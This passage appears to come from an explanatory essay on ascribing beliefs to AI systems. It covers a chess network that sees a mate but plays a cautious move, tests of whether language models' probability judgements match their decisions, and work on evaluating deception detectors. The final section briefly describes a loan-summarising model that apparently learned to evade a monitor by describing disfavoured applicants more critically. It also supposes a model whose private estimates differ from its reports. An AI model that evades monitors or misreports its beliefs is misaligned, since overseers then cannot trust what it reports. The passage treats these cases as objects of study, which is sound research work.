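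In one mate-in-two puzzle, the earliest layers favoured queen moves. Later layers favoured captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and the winning knight sacrifice ranked first only at the end. In other puzzles, the winning move ranked first in an earlier layer, but the full network played a different move. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, except that they kept puzzles the network failed in this way. They also required the network to give each later move by the winning side a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played, to ensure that it missed only the first move.

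Anyone who picks the best guess from fifteen layers afterwards will find some apparent solutions by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and the link in L12H12 again mattered. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, and only the final processing step displaced it. Luck in an early layer can't easily explain these results.

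The winning lines that the network missed involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of cases, and about three-quarters of the winning moves gave check. In 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play. To measure this preference, they used formulas from an old version of Stockfish for features such as each king's safety and the strength of each side's threats. Early and middle layers favoured moves that increased the player's own threats, while late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

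They then *steered* the network by changing its activations at the second-last layer. They used ordinary positions to calculate a change that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, or about 6,200. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

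This is strong evidence that caution contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering merely lets the network play an answer it had already found, because with steering the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. A bolder player will make some correct sacrifices without having worked them out. Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal experiments on only one network, though they found forgotten puzzles in several. They also don't know exactly how the network implements its caution.

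To check whether training had taught the network to decline these sacrifices, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, so the training target would have favoured the sacrifice if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. Caution works in ordinary games, and the network seems to apply it even in positions where it doesn't. The last layer still makes the network much stronger overall. The full network is rated about 600 points above the version that stops one layer earlier, which by the usual formula means scoring roughly 97% against it.

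### Seeing the mate and playing something else

An opponent who takes the intentional stance predicts the mate, but the network plays a quiet move. In 1971 Dennett advised using the design stance for errors like this. That works here because the steering experiment uses design-stance reasoning, but most opponents can't experiment on the network's layers.

She could instead revise the beliefs she ascribes and say that the network doesn't realise the sacrifice works. There is some evidence against this. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output rated the position after the winning move more highly than the position after the move the network chose. However, the network was shown each position separately, so these ratings establish only that it would evaluate the sacrifice correctly once it was on the board, and it may not have done so beforehand.

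Or she could say instead that the network wants to win safely. This would help her predict its play, much as "it thinks it should get its queen out early" helped against the program in Dennett's story. But nothing is safer than a mate in two, so a rational player who wanted safety would choose it too. "It is wary of giving up pieces" describes the network better than any belief or goal that would make its move rational.

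We often say that a chess player saw a queen sacrifice but didn't trust it. Stich argued that we describe such lapses easily, although an ideally rational player would never have them. The description suits the network fairly well, because the winning move still has some probability. In one forgotten mate in two, that probability was 5.8%, and cutting the link in L12H12 reduced it to 1.0%, so the prediction was still affecting the output. But if the network always plays its most probable move, it would have played the same wrong move with or without the link.

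So in that position the network contains a prediction of the mate, but its move doesn't depend on that prediction. By the working definition, it resembles the weather model there, although it uses much the same machinery to anticipate in the puzzles it solves. Someone watching only the moves couldn't tell this network from one that had never represented the mate, because both would miss it.

What we count as the system also matters. When Sandmann and colleagues turned the programmed search back on, the complete engine found the forgotten solutions if it had enough time. It needed more search starting from the last layer's cautious probabilities than it would have needed with the previous layer's. The engine can therefore anticipate a mate that its network alone would miss.

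### One number behind sixteen answers

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, have no agreed goal comparable to winning at chess, yet people readily ascribe beliefs to them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that users credited the early chatbot ELIZA with understanding because of superficial cues. Such an impression may therefore reflect the observer more than the system. A better test of an ascribed belief is whether it predicts answers that the observer hasn't seen.

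Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on nine models, using 500 cases from each of three fields. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts. It gave a probability for one, chose among five grades of likelihood for two, and made a yes-or-no decision for the other 13.

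Twelve of the decisions came in groups of three that should have the same answer. In the first version of one group, missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. If the probability of disease is *p*, testing is better when 2*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one third. The second version offers a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise, which is worth taking under the same condition. The third tells the model to act if the probability is above 33.3%. The other groups used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

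Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number, *z*, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no prompt, the chance of a yes depends on *z* through the equation

log odds of yes = α + β × (log odds of *z*),

where α and β are fixed for that prompt and β is positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. If α is 2.2 and β is 2, for example, a model with *z* at 0.1 says yes 10% of the time, at 0.25 half the time, and at 0.5 about 90% of the time. For the prompt that asks for a probability, the answers centre on *z* itself.

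They estimated these relationships from some of the cases. In new cases, they inferred *z* from a model's probability judgements and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. If the judgements and decisions had nothing in common, a single number would not help predict one from the other.

For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability. Using two numbers for *z* instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, asking once for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive success of using all the other answers.

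Smolin and Wilder also estimated the relationships in two fields and used them to predict decisions in the third. The predictions stayed accurate for the strongest models but got considerably worse for the weaker ones. Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. When the decision was presented as a bet, they often said yes only at a higher *z*, even though the payoffs were equivalent. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which Smolin and Wilder plotted it. They note that avoiding bets needn't be irrational, since it could reflect a dislike of risk.

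Some of the weaker models may look more consistent than they are, because the analysis dropped every case in which a model failed to give 16 usable answers. That left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and all of them for GPT-5.6 Terra. The test also covers only single decisions about questions with two possible answers. A model that is consistent in these might be much less consistent in a long conversation.

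In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a patient's case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two conversations with the same model can therefore involve different beliefs about the same patient, and the inferred belief belongs partly to the model and partly to the text it has just produced.

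### When the goals are unknown too

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt Dennett's view of belief in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. As with the man sheltering under a tree, an observer has to assume a desire before she can infer a belief from behaviour. She can usually guess what an animal wants, but with a language model she may see only its answers and have to guess both its beliefs and its desires. Many combinations of the two would then fit the answers equally well.

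A dog that whines at the door and then just plays in the garden may have wanted its owner to believe it needed the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical. Smith and colleagues think the same uncertainty affects a language model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised it for mentioning them. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which could be a plan to fool the monitor or just a habit.

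The obvious remedy is to change the situation and see what the model does, but this is harder with language models than with dogs. If an experimenter describes a new situation, the model may change its belief, play a role, or say something it "believes" to be false, and its words may be the same in all three cases. Also, in ordinary conversation a model only produces words, so its actions can't contradict what it says the way a person's can.

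Smolin and Wilder avoid part of this difficulty by telling the model what to aim for. If they tell it that missing a disease is twice as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, they don't have to guess how much weight it gives to a missed disease. The strongest model's decisions also came close to the thresholds in its instructions, which suggests that it was using roughly the aims it had been given.

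But the method uses the model's reported probabilities to set the scale of *z*. If a model privately estimated every patient's risk at twice what it reported, but made all its decisions to match the reports, it would get the same score as an honest model. Dennett might reply that an estimate which never affects anything the model does is not a belief, but the estimate might affect something later, outside the test. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act, such as models that write and run software, because what such a model does to a program can contradict what it has told the user.
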